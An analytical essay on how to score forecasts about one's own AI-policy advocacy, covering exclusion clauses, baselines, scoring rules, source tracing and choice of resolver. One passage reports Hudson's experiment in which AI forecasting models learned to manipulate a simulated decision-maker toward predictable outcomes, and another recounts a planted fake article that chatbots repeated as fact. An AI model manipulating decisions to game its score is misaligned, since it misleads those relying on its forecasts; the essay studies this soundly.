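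Suppose a hypothetical signatory, an engineer at an AI company, forecasts a 30% chance that the US government will back the effort by 31 December 2027.

The engineer first has to define who can act for the government. New Jersey congressman Josh Gottheimer endorsed the letter (Office of Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026), but one member of Congress can't commit the United States to anything. President Trump, by contrast, called in September for leaving AI "exactly where it is" (Gold, *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, 2026). By early October he had also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). The prediction should therefore require a formal act, such as a law, an executive order or an international agreement, that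 commits federal money or staff.

The other signatories' acts should not count. More signatures would show that the letter is popular among AI workers, not that governments support it. But a clause that lists the signatories would be hard to apply. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list saved on 28 July, includes 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. By 2 August there were 1,324, according to the blogger Willison (2026). If a signatory later took a government job, the resolver might have no way of knowing. It would be easier to exclude current employees of AI companies and anyone who left one in the previous twelve months, because employment usually leaves a public record.

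The clause also shouldn't treat the signatories as a single organisation. The Decoder reports that they disagree with each other, and excluding every signatory's co-authors and funders as well would remove much of the field from the count.

There is a good case for excluding the employers' acts. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company helped shape the letter's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* quotes a statement in which OpenAI also said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. If OpenAI itself paid for an international research centre, that would not show that the government had backed one.

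But the exclusion should cover only what the companies do themselves. Altman also said he had discussed the need to pace AI development with White House officials. If the clause excluded every government act that an AI company had argued for, it would probably exclude any act that could make the prediction true. Acts by officials whom signatories or companies briefed should therefore still count, and a resolver could never trace all of those officials' conversations anyway. It makes sense to exclude a decision that an official can take alone if that official worked for an AI company within the past year. If such an official only drafts an order that the president signs, the order should count.

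Joint acts by the government and the companies are harder cases. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as a formal version of industry self-regulation. Amodei signed both the accord and the letter. On 3 December, the heads of the government's AI task force and company leaders agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's goals, including hiring external safety auditors by the end of the month (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026).

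The accord would not make the engineer's prediction true, because it does not set up an international effort. A later agreement with foreign governments might make it true, even if AI companies also signed it. The resolver could ignore everything the companies had promised and check whether the rest of the agreement still met the criteria. It would if the government had committed $50 million to an international programme, but not if the president had only praised the companies for promising to hire auditors.

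The engineer's clause could therefore read:

An act does not count toward the prediction if it was done by an AI company, its employees, anyone who left such a company in the previous twelve months, or anyone they paid to act. A formal act of the US government counts even if any of them argued for it, unless one of them made the decision alone. If the government acts jointly with AI companies, only the government's own commitments count.

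### Whether exclusion removes the point of the project

People who run advocacy projects may object that persuading others is their whole purpose. If the resolver ignores every adoption the institute helped bring about, it will count only those the institute had nothing to do with, which are little evidence of whether the institute did its job.

This is a good objection to a clause that excludes every result the predictor influenced, but it is much weaker against one that excludes only the predictor's own acts and those it paid for. If the director spends a week with a developer who then chooses the template, the adoption still counts, although the visit doesn't. Similarly, if one of the three advocacy groups behind SB 53 had forecast that the bill would pass, the legislature's vote would have counted in full, and only the group's own briefings and press releases would have been excluded.

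*Pacing the Frontier* has already had an effect of this kind. About a week after its publication, the AI Futures Project, a group outside the companies, published *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which makes proposals for domestic regulation. If the engineer had predicted that outside groups would respond with proposals, this paper would count, because the letter prompted it but the signatories didn't write it.

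Which contributions to exclude also depends on the event being predicted. If the letter's organisers had forecast that 1,000 employees would sign, the signatures would be the outcome, so the count should leave out only the organisers' own signatures and any they had paid for.

Some help is hard to classify as either persuasion or payment. For example, the institute might lend a developer an engineer for a month to build the template into the developer's reporting software. No money would change hands, but the help may be worth more than the $15,000 that each start-up received. The clause could treat free work above some limit, say five working days per developer, as payment. Any such limit is arbitrary, and the director's week-long visit would only just fall within this one, but choosing it in advance is better than arguing later about what counts as payment.

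A similar problem arises if a busy official copies the institute's text into government guidance almost word for word. The guidance should count as the government's act because the official had the authority to refuse the text, but it is weaker evidence of careful support than guidance that officials wrote themselves. The resolver could record the copying next to the result without changing the count.

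The compliance officer's company also stays in the count, because she has no tie to the institute and took no money from it. An exclusion clause also can't settle whether a developer the director visited would have adopted the template anyway. Answering that requires an estimate of what would have happened without the project.

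## Comparing the result with what would have happened without the project

A baseline is an estimate of what would have happened without the project. The alternative to an exclusion clause is to count everything and then subtract the baseline:

effect = result with the project − expected result without it

The prediction must be about an event that could happen without the project. If the institute had never written its template, nobody could have adopted it, so the baseline for adoptions is zero and every adoption looks like an achievement. A fairer prediction is that at least five AI developers will report incidents on the same form, whoever wrote it. Without the institute, they might have settled on a regulator's form or copied a large competitor's.

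Suppose a forecaster gives this event a 45% chance by the end of 2027 if a funder pays for the project and a 35% chance if the funder declines. These are conditional forecasts, meaning each probability assumes a stated action. The expected effect is 45 − 35 = 10 percentage points, or one extra success for every ten such projects. If each project costs $300,000, an extra success costs $3 million. A funder who ignored the 35% baseline would divide $300,000 by 0.45 and get about $667,000 per success.

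Once the deadline has passed, the result is either 1 or 0, so the formula gives 1 − 0.35 = 0.65 for a success and 0 − 0.35 = −0.35 for a failure. Neither is close to the true effect of 0.10, which shows up only in the average over many such projects: 0.45 × 0.65 + 0.55 × (−0.35) = 0.10. Even with a perfectly accurate baseline, a funder would need about 100 independent projects like this one for the average to be two standard errors above zero.

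The institute should still apply the exclusion clause and leave out its own documents before subtracting a baseline. Its six policy briefs would not exist without the project, so their baseline is zero and all six would otherwise count as the project's effect.

### The forecast that nobody can score

If the funder pays for the project, the 45% forecast will eventually get a Brier score, but the 35% forecast never will, because nobody can observe a 2027 in which the funder declined. The forecaster could have written 5% instead of 35% and received the same score, and the project's effect would have looked like 40 points. An institute that wants its grant renewed therefore has a reason to understate the forecast without the project. *Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, includes the same limit in its model of a firm that pays an expert for advice. The expert's pay can depend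 on the forecast and on what happened, but not on what would have happened after a different decision.

An outsider with no stake in the grant may still misreport to get a better score. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of an intensive-care unit that uses predicted mortality to decide who gets extra care. One type of patient has a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. The outcome is easier to predict without the care, so an honest forecaster expects a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 if the hospital withholds it and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 if the hospital provides it. By falsely claiming that extra care would raise mortality above 90%, the forecaster can get the hospital to withhold it, which leaves the claim untested and gives the forecaster the better expected score.

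The temptation is much weaker for the template. An honest forecaster expects a score of 0.2475 if the funder pays and 0.2275 if the funder declines, so a forecaster who cared only about accuracy would get a slightly better (lower) score if the project never started. That forecaster could stop it by reporting 30% instead of 45% for the funded project.

Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that this problem has no general solution with a single forecaster if the funder always picks the option that looks best and the scoring rule treats all outcomes alike. A funder who rewards some outcomes more than others can do better. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that giving the expert a share in the project's success produces an honest recommendation, and that selling shares at a range of prices also reveals how much value the expert expects from the project. But the shares pay the same whatever the expert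 wrote about the rejected option, so the funder learns enough to make the decision but not enough to calculate the project's effect.

### Letting chance decide

One remedy is to make the decision partly at random. As Hudson reports, Chen and colleagues showed in 2011 that a decision-maker can get accurate conditional forecasts this way if every option has some chance of being chosen.

For example, the funder could announce a 90% chance of paying for the template and a 10% chance of declining, and then draw lots. Afterwards the funder divides the forecaster's Brier score by the probability of whichever option came up. An honest forecaster expects

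0.9 × (0.2475 / 0.9) + 0.1 × (0.2275 / 0.1) = 0.475,

which is just the sum of the scores for the two options. The odds cancel out, so the forecaster gains nothing by trying to change them. A forecaster who reports a baseline of 5% instead of 35% now expects 0.565, which is worse by 0.09.

The method requires the funder to accept a one-in-ten chance of turning down a project it believes in. Hudson objects that people often cannot commit to taking a sufficiently bad option at random, and may not know the exact odds they give each option. A foundation with forty borderline applications could probably choose at random, since it has to reject some anyway, but a legislature is not going to decide on a bill that way. The method also assumes that the forecaster cares about the score. An institute would accept a Brier score that is 0.09 worse in return for a $300,000 grant, so the forecaster should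 be someone who doesn't receive the grant.

### Competing forecasters

Hudson proposes a method that needs no lottery. Two or more forecasters each give a probability for every option. The funder compares the options using the most favourable forecast for each and picks the best one. The funder later scores each forecaster by how far they beat the average of the others, which makes the scoring zero-sum.

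Suppose two forecasters both know that the true chance of the outcome is 45% with the project and 35% without it. One falsely reports 30% with the project, hoping that the funder will decline. The other reports 45%, and the funder uses the higher figure and funds the project. The dishonest forecaster then expects a Brier score of 0.27, which loses to the honest forecaster's 0.2475. If both are honest, they tie whether or not the funder pays, so neither has a reason to prefer the more predictable option.

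Hudson proves that in equilibrium, where no forecaster could do better by changing only their own report, the funder always takes the better option and the forecasts for that option are honest. The guarantee is weaker for the option the funder rejects, which is the baseline. Forecasters gain nothing by lying about it, but a small lie doesn't hurt them either.

A large lie about the baseline is risky because a rival can expose it. If one forecaster reports a baseline of 5%, the other can claim 46%, and the funder will then decline the project. The true chance is 35%, so the second forecaster wins, being off by 11 points rather than 30. A reported baseline of 28% would be safe, because a rival would have to be off by more than 10 points to expose an error of seven. In this example, any baseline from 25% to 45% is stable, so the project's apparent effect could be anything from 0 to 20 points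 when the true effect is 10. A funder who wants the exact figure has to reintroduce some randomness, although Hudson shows that the lottery then only needs to include options the funder would be willing to take.

The proofs assume that all the forecasters know the same true probabilities, which is rarely the case in AI governance. For example, the institute's staff know which developers have privately promised to adopt the template, while outsiders don't. A forecaster who knows more than the rival about one option can expect to win if the funder chooses it, and so again has a reason to steer the funder toward that option. Hudson lists unequal information as a problem for future work.

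Hudson also tested the idea on small AI models in a simulated environment with eight possible actions, eight outcomes and eight context variables. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities of the outcomes. A simulated decision-maker tended to choose the actions whose predicted outcomes it valued most, and the training let each model score better by influencing that choice. Models with ordinary training became the most accurate about the action the decision-maker took, because they steered the decision-maker towards actions with predictable outcomes. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, accuracy across all eight actions and the decision-maker's results both kept improving.

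In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to manipulate. They lost this behavior faster and more completely when two slightly different predictions from the same model competed than when the reward for manipulation was just removed. These results support the theory, but the competing predictions came from copies of one model, so the forecasters' information was about as close to equal as it can get.

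### Baselines a small institute can afford

Most institutes will have to rely on rougher methods. The cheapest is to ask outsiders for forecasts before the project starts. The institute could ask five outsiders how likely five developers are to share a form by the end of 2027 if nobody writes the template, and leave the median answer with a third party. Nobody will be able to score these forecasts either, but the outsiders have no grant at stake. The institute can also ask them about similar events that no project is trying to influence, and check their accuracy on those.

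Another method is to compare the developers the institute contacts with similar ones it leaves alone. Suppose it contacts ten developers, and the number using a shared form rises from one to five. Among ten others of similar size and reporting habits, the number rises from one to three. The contacted group gained four users and the comparison group gained two, so the estimated effect is two additional developers using the form.

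The institute has to choose the comparison group before it knows the results, and the groups must not influence each other. If the compliance officer who read the published forecast worked for a developer in the comparison group, her decision would make the project look less effective than it was. Comparisons between states have the same weakness. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that the company helped to pass SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois. New York is therefore a poor baseline for measuring Anthropic's influence in California.

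Even a careful comparison will be misleading if the institute visits the developers that seem keenest. It can avoid this by choosing at random. If it has forty developers on its list and can visit only twenty before 2028, it could draw lots for those twenty places and visit the others later. This would disrupt the project very little, because half the developers would have to wait anyway. But forty developers is a small sample. If six of the visited developers and three of the others adopted a shared form, the gap would be 15 percentage points with a standard error of about 13, so chance could easily explain it.

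### An experiment with Brazilian mayors

Hjort, Moreira and colleagues ran a much larger experiment of this kind in *How Research Affects Policy* (2021). They worked with Brazil's National Confederation of Municipalities, which held a convention for newly elected and re-elected mayors in late 2016. The researchers randomly selected 881 of 1,818 mayors and invited them to a 45-minute session on reminder letters to taxpayers. The presenter explained what studies had found about the letters' effect on tax payments and showed an example letter. The other 937 mayors were not invited.

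Fifteen to 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had received invitations phoned the municipalities and asked whether they sent reminders. The interviewers reached at least one official in 81% of the municipalities. In the uninvited group, 31.7% of the answers were yes. Attending the session raised that share by 10.3 percentage points.

Hjort and colleagues compared all the mayors they had invited with all those they hadn't, and attributed the whole difference to the 37.9% of invited mayors who attended. An effect of 10.3 points among attendees therefore corresponds to a gap of only about four points between the full groups. Comparing attendees with everyone else would have been misleading, because younger and university-educated mayors were more likely to attend and might have adopted the letters anyway.

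About 42 in every 100 attending mayors ended up using reminders. If they would otherwise have resembled the uninvited group, about 32 of those 42 would have done so without the session, which leaves about 10 who used reminders because of it. An organiser who claimed all 42 would overstate the effect about fourfold.

The estimate is also imprecise, even though the experiment was large. Its standard error is 5.3 points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0 to 21 points. If an experiment with 1,818 municipalities can barely distinguish the effect of a session from zero, an institute with forty developers should not expect a precise answer.

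The researchers chose reminder letters, a cheap, simple and uncontroversial policy, and mayors heard about them from an organisation they trusted. Hjort and colleagues warn that costlier or more contentious policies may not spread as easily. They also can't rule out that a recommendation without the evidence would have worked as well. An incident-reporting template resembles a reminder letter in many ways, but a federal law on frontier AI has very little in common with one. There is only one US Congress, so there is no control group for a campaign to pass such a law. A campaign could randomise which congressional offices it briefs and compare how many members from briefed and unbriefed offices sponsor a bill, but that would not measure the campaign's effect on whether the bill passes.

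### Amodei's plan and the midterm elections

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines possible US legislation for the most advanced AI in five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI systems building ever better AI systems), and pacing the frontier as a whole. If Congress passes a law with mandatory testing in 2027, Anthropic's supporters may well call the plan a success.

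But the midterm elections had already made such a law much more likely. In mid-September, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that the industry's warnings were meeting "political intransigence" in Washington. Then Democrats won control of Congress. The day after the vote, Hashim predicted in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that a bill with tough safety standards and mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models would pass in the first few months of 2027. By 7 November, Democrats were planning to introduce many AI bills in January, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). All of this happened more than three weeks before Amodei published the plan.

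Hashim's forecast is close to the baseline the formula needs, since an outsider recorded it in advance. Its main weakness is that it gives no probability, only the judgment that strong legislation had become "much more likely". Hashim also thought President Trump might sign such a bill, but that nothing was certain. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) puts more weight on the risk of a presidential veto. Two informed readers of the same election could therefore start from quite different baselines.

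The date of the baseline is a problem too. Amodei's campaign did not begin on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, had already called for slower progress in September, so a forecast from early November includes whatever that essay achieved. A baseline for the whole campaign would have to date from August, when nobody knew who would win the elections. The forecaster would then need four conditional forecasts of a mandatory-testing law by the end of 2027. With invented numbers, they might look like this:

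| Election result | Without the campaign | With the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans keep Congress | 5% | 7% |
| Democrats win Congress | 55% | 58% |

Comparing the first forecast with the last would show a rise of 53 points during the campaign. The election accounts for 50 of those points, and the campaign adds only three after a Democratic win.

Passage of the law would then be very weak evidence that the campaign had any effect. Suppose a funder gives a 50% chance to the hypothesis that the campaign raised the probability from 55% to 58%, and a 50% chance to the hypothesis that it did nothing. If the law passes, Bayes' rule gives

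(0.5 × 0.58) / (0.5 × 0.58 + 0.5 × 0.55) = 0.29 / 0.565 ≈ 51%.

If the law fails, the probability drops to about 48%. The funder learns almost nothing either way.

A narrower event would be more informative. Hashim expected mandatory testing but did not mention a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. If outsiders had given such a limit a 5% chance of becoming law without Amodei's plan and a 10% chance with it, seeing it in a law would raise the funder's probability from 50% to 67%. A requirement for embedded evaluators would be less informative, because Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence had already advocated something similar.

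Other people were pushing in the same direction at the same time. Trahan (2026) argued in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* on 1 December that voters had backed AI guardrails and that Democrats could not wait until 2028 to deliver them. Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, had already co-written a frontier-AI bill, the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all pleaded for strict limits on the same day, VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported on 2 December in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. The election may have caused some of this. Hashim had predicted that AI companies would soften their opposition to regulation to avoid upsetting the new Congress.

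The plan could also have lowered the chance of a law. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic. If some legislators came to see mandatory testing as one company's project, a law might pass despite the plan.

### Attribution and contribution

Evaluators of policy advocacy usually distinguish attribution from contribution. Attribution means estimating how much of a result a campaign caused, which is what the formula tries to do. Contribution is the weaker claim that the campaign was one of several causes. The evaluator John Mayne developed contribution analysis to test such claims. Someone using it writes down each step by which the project was supposed to work, looks for evidence that each step happened, and checks whether something else explains the result better.

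If a developer adopted the template after a visit from the director, the steps might be that its safety team asked for the template, its lawyers compared it with others, and its management approved it. Emails and meeting notes could confirm each step, or refute the claim by showing that the lawyers had chosen the template before the visit. If every step held up, the institute could reasonably say that it contributed, but not by how many percentage points it raised the chance of adoption.

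Amodei claims that recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice tell the companies they turned down, which then "almost without fail" become more interested in it. Evaluators could partly check this by asking those companies when they changed their practices and why. Amodei's broader idea is that Anthropic could make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be if the company did not exist, but nobody can observe what would have happened without Anthropic.

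Attribution is also difficult when several groups campaign for the same law. Suppose a bill passes with the support of two groups and needed both. Subtracting the baseline gives each group an effect of 100 percentage points, for a total of 200. If either group's support would have been enough, each has an effect of zero, even though the bill would have failed if neither had supported it. These figures are correct, but a funder cannot use them to divide the credit. The same problem applies to SB 53, which had three official sponsors as well as Anthropic's support.

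Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt argued in *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (2011) that politics is too irregular for anyone to measure the effect of a single campaign. The same tactics can fail for years and then succeed when circumstances change, and opponents adapt to whatever worked last time. They recommended that funders judge advocacy organisations over the long term, by their influence and ability to adapt, instead of measuring each campaign.

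That advice suits a federal law better than it suits the template. The institute has forty developers to approach, so it can estimate an effect, at least roughly. There is only one Congress, so an evaluator of Amodei's plan would do better to compare drafts of the bill and ask the staff who wrote them, to find out whether legislators took a particular clause from the plan.

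## Which evidence counts and who judges it

Exclusion clauses and baselines help only if the resolver can find out what happened, and the easiest source to find is often the predictor. Suppose the institute announces that another developer, the invented company Larkfield, has adopted its template. A year later, a web search might find a dozen pages that agree, but they might all be based on the institute's announcement.

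### How one statement becomes many sources

Self-citation is the easiest kind of self-generated evidence to spot. The institute's name is on its six briefs, and in Harel's example the scholar's name was on the paper that counted towards its own prediction.

Other kinds of evidence hide where a claim came from. An article carries the reporter's name even if the reporter only rewrote the institute's press release without phoning Larkfield, and a report commissioned by the institute carries the consultant's name. Surveys are harder to judge because respondents may have no tie to the institute. But if the institute pays for a survey that asks developers whether they "use elements of" its template, most could truthfully say yes, because nearly every incident form shares some element with it, such as a space for the date.

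A claim on a wiki page can even appear to confirm itself through circular reporting. Suppose one of the institute's staff adds Larkfield to a wiki's list of adopters without a reference. A journalist copies the list into an article, and another editor later cites that article as the missing reference.

Copying is common in ordinary news too. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) describes a program that compared the wording of 200,000 English-language news articles from 2017 to 2019 and matched 18.9% of them with a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the collection and many copies had no partner in it. The researchers examined 150 matched pairs and found that 123 were real copies. Most of these were news-agency stories or articles shared between outlets with the same owner, and only eight reproduced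 a press release.

Press releases may become news more often than that low figure indicates. The program found 92% of the copies that the researchers had lightly edited, but none of the 600 that language models had reworded. It would probably also miss a news story that thoroughly rewrites the institute's press release.

People often treat reports with a common origin as if they were independent. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) cites studies of this tendency, which is called "correlation neglect".

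In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain reported that he had posted a made-up article on his own website that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs. Within 24 hours, he wrote, ChatGPT and Google's AI products were repeating this as fact, though Anthropic's Claude was not. Claims that matter to debates about AI rules can spread in the same way.

Futurism, Newser, eDiscovery Today's *He Set Out to Fool* (2026) and Namibian Sun's *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* (2026) all retell or reprint Germain's BBC account, so someone who cites them alongside the BBC to argue for stricter rules for AI search still has only one source. A commenter on Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026) also tried the chatbot Grok, which described the article as a deliberate fake. That doesn't confirm Germain's account either, because Grok probably got that description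 from the coverage.

Germain's account may well be accurate. He wrote that he had asked other people to repeat his test. If one of them had published the results separately, there would be a second source.

### Tracing each item to its origin

Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, call the place where a chain of sources begins an "evidence root". They examined 256 answers that had passed a correctness check, all from Yuanbao, a search assistant made by the Chinese company Tencent. Of these, 85 (33.2%) cited several web pages that went back to the same root. A resolver can therefore reach the right answer while misjudging how well the evidence supports it.

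To count roots instead of pages, the resolver can follow these steps:

1. Find out who observed the event. For an adoption, this is someone who has seen the developer use the form.
2. Follow each item's citations back until they reach that observer or run out.
3. Merge items that have the same origin.
4. Drop any item that ends at an excluded party, or that an excluded party paid for.
5. Count the origins that remain.

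Suppose the resolver finds eight items that describe Larkfield as an adopter:

| Item | Origin | What the resolver does |
|---|---|---|
| The institute's press release | The institute | Drops it |
| A news article that rewrites the press release | The institute | Merges it with the press release and drops it |
| A reprint of that article on another site | The institute | Merges it with the press release and drops it |
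| A wiki page that cites the article | The institute | Merges it with the press release and drops it |
| A consultant's report that the institute paid for | The institute | Drops it |
| Larkfield's published safety framework, which contains the template | Larkfield | Counts it |
| A newspaper article that quotes the framework | Larkfield | Merges it with the framework |
| A regulator's review of incident reports that Larkfield filed on the template | The regulator's staff | Counts it |

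Two origins remain, Larkfield and the regulator. They both confirm the same adoption, so Larkfield still adds only one developer to the institute's total.

If the regulator had merely quoted Larkfield's framework, its review and the framework would count as a single origin. One origin would be enough in this case, because Larkfield knows which form it uses and anyone can check the framework. Requiring two origins makes more sense when the evidence is someone's word, such as an unnamed employee's remark to a reporter.

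Merging two items should preserve the useful information in both. Medical reviewers face the same problem when a single trial produces several papers. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) explains that the Cochrane Handbook, a guide to reviewing clinical research, instructs them to link the papers and treat the trial as the unit, while keeping the useful information from each paper. The newspaper article about Larkfield might likewise give the date the company switched forms, which matters if the deadline is close.

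Some chains of sources end before they reach anyone who observed the fact. For example, a blog post might list Larkfield as an adopter without saying how its author knows. The resolver should record the origin as unknown and leave the item out of the count, but could also ask Larkfield by email. A written reply would settle the matter faster than tracing another ten web pages.

### Causing an event and being its only witness

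Tracing shows where the evidence for an event came from. It doesn't show whether the predictor helped cause the event, though people often confuse the two. The three advocacy groups that helped bring about SB 53 had good reason to announce its signing. Even if every news article about the signing had copied their press release, the law would still count, because the official text proves that it exists.

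The compliance officer's company is nearly the opposite case. The institute didn't pay or lobby it, but suppose the company uses the template only internally and the institute knows this from a private email. The adoption is real, but the institute is the only public source for it, so the resolver can't count it until the company confirms it.

The evidence that the three paid start-ups use the template may be excellent. If they publish their incident forms, anyone can check. The resolver still excludes them because the institute paid them. The resolution criteria therefore need one rule for whose use of the template counts and a separate rule for whose testimony to accept as evidence.

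A document can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose a government report includes the sentence "Five developers use the template" and gives the institute as its source. The report counts towards the target of ten policy documents that cite the template, but it adds no evidence that there are five adopters, because the figure came from the institute.

An official text also proves only what is in it. If a campaign group claims that it wrote section 4 of a new law, the statute book shows that section 4 exists but not who wrote it.

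### How bibliometrics treats self-citation

Researchers in bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, have long dealt with authors who raise their own citation counts by citing themselves. *Exploring the dynamics of self-citations and their role in shaping scientific impact* (Mrowinski, Buczek and Fronczak, 2025) found that, in a database of mostly computer-science papers, self-citations made up 16% of all citations for the average author with at least ten papers. Among the world's most-cited researchers, the rate varies by field from 4.47% in economics and business to 20.88% in physics and astronomy, according to *Self-citation pattern among world's top 2 % of the scientists*.

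These figures depend on how self-citation is defined. Mrowinski and colleagues counted only citations by authors to their own papers. Baccini and Petrovich (2023) describe a broader definition that includes citations by co-authors, and another that includes citations by anyone at the same institution. The *Frequently Asked Questions* of a widely used database of top-cited scientists uses the co-author definition, so if one of a paper's ten authors later cites it, the citation counts as a self-citation for all ten. The exclusion list for the template works the same way, since it includes the outside experts who co-wrote the form.

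A narrow definition of ties, such as one that counts only self-citations, can miss most of them. *Where Do Your Citations Come From?* (Alam, 2026) presents a free tool that sorts a researcher's citations by how closely the citing authors are connected to the researcher. In one example, an anonymous scholar has a self-citation rate of only 4.4%, but just 80.3% of the citations come from people with no detected connection. For another scholar, the figures are 17.8% and 64%. The tool puts citations with too little information to classify in a separate category, rather than treating missing data as proof of independence. Alam warns against using the scores to judge the quality of research, because a low share of outside citations may only mean that the field is small.

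Subtracting self-citations doesn't undo all their effects either. Researchers tend to cite papers that already have many citations, so an author's early self-citations can attract citations from others. Mrowinski and colleagues simulated this using the citation histories of about 15,000 scientists. In one version they left out self-citations. In the other they included them, let them influence which papers other people cited, and removed them at the end. The second version gave a higher average h-index, which is the largest number h for which a researcher has h papers with at least h citations each. In extreme cases it was nearly 50% higher.

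The size of that effect depends on the strong assumption that other people always favour papers with many citations. But the simulation also left out any extra outside citations that self-citation might attract, since both versions gave each scientist the same total number of outside citations. *Billions at Stake* (2025) reports an earlier finding by Fowler and Aksnes that each self-citation leads to about three further citations over five years. Self-citation could be the cause of only some of these, because good papers attract citations from their authors and from others.

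Removing the institute's six briefs from the total corrects the count but doesn't remove the briefs' influence on the other documents. If a regulator's staff found the template through one of the briefs and cited the template in official guidance, that guidance still counts. A funder who wants to know how many documents would have cited the template without the briefs needs a baseline instead.

### Choosing the resolver

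Good rules about evidence don't help much if the institute applies them to its own forecast, as grantmakers do when they score themselves. On Metaculus, only administrators can resolve questions, so question writers can't judge their own or choose who does. In competitions, Metaculus can also correct a mistaken resolution later, although it doesn't normally award new prizes.

Some market creators instead agree not to trade. One Manifold user, for example, promised not to trade in a market that would depend on the user's own statistical test. This works when the creator has nothing else at stake. The institute can't abstain like this, because it has already published a 70% forecast about its own project and will look better if the forecast comes true.

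*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) describes other arrangements, used by betting platforms. At Kalshi, a regulated US exchange, staff check each result against sources named in advance, and a committee handles unclear cases. Polymarket uses a system called UMA, in which someone proposes a result and puts down a deposit. The result stands if nobody objects within a set period of between two hours and two days. People dispute only about 1.5% of proposals, and holders of UMA's digital token vote to settle those.

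A question settled by vote still needs clear wording. One Polymarket question, which drew over $200 million in trading, asked whether the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July 2025. He attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, and participants disagreed over whether that was a suit. Token holders voted "no", and some traders complained that a few powerful holders had decided the result. UMA's co-founder denied any manipulation. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) recounts the case and notes that a small group can sway such votes if it holds enough tokens or if few others take part.

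The institute could use the objection period without the tokens. When it publishes the forecast, it would name an outside resolver and a replacement in case the resolver becomes unavailable. In January 2028 the resolver would publish a draft result with the origin of every item. Anyone, including developers listed by mistake, could object within two weeks.

A paid resolver who hopes for more work from the institute may not want to disappoint it. The institute would reduce that pressure by depositing a fixed fee with a third party before the forecast begins. Payment would also make the resolver one of the institute's contractors under the exclusion clause, but this does no harm as long as the resolver only judges evidence and doesn't supply any.

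The resolver's time is a bigger constraint. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports that careful resolution by hand took an average of 13 minutes per question, even with help from AI. Metaculus sets a limit of about 15 minutes for most questions, which leaves little time to follow long chains of citations. The institute should therefore submit a file with one original document for each adopter it claims. The resolver would then have five documents to open, which would take 15 minutes at three minutes each. Because the institute chooses what goes into the file, the resolver should also check that none of the five developers has since dropped the template.

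### Questions that resolve to the crowd's opinion

Some forecasting questions are self-resolving, meaning the answer is whatever the forecasters believe at the end. This can look attractive in AI governance, where many important questions have no official answer. For example, a platform might ask whether the template improved incident reporting and use the forecasters' final median as the result.

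The weakness is that a forecaster then does best by guessing what the others will say. If forecasters expect the template to impress the others, they should all forecast a high number, even if incident reports have become worse. A forecaster who has read those reports gains no advantage, because the score doesn't depend on any outside fact. The institute's staff could also submit forecasts to push the median up, which would be the clearest case of self-generated evidence.

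A platform can make manipulation harder by closing the question at a random moment and using the latest forecast as the answer. But if ten of the fifty forecasters work for the institute and all fifty are equally active, there is still a one-in-five chance that one of those ten decides the result.

Forecasting enthusiasts have doubts about such questions too. Metaculus (2020) asked what its users would think of self-resolving questions at the end of 2022. The median prediction from 45 forecasters was −0.429, but the result was −0.772, which suggests that users liked these questions less than the forecasters expected.

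A better judge would be a panel of outsiders who made no forecast. They would read a sample of incident reports from before and after the change, without knowing which form each developer used. They would still be giving an opinion, but about the reports rather than about each other.

### Language models as resolvers

Language models could do much of this work cheaply. Bosse and colleagues had models write 1,499 forecasting questions in autumn 2025 and resolve them in January 2026. The largest group, 337 questions, was about regulatory and policy actions. An expert checked 100 randomly chosen questions and found that three should have been cancelled and that the models had resolved four incorrectly. From this, the researchers estimate that about 96% of the questions were sound and that the models resolved about 95% correctly. Metaculus has historically cancelled about 8% of its questions,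 so the models wrote sound questions at least as often as people do.

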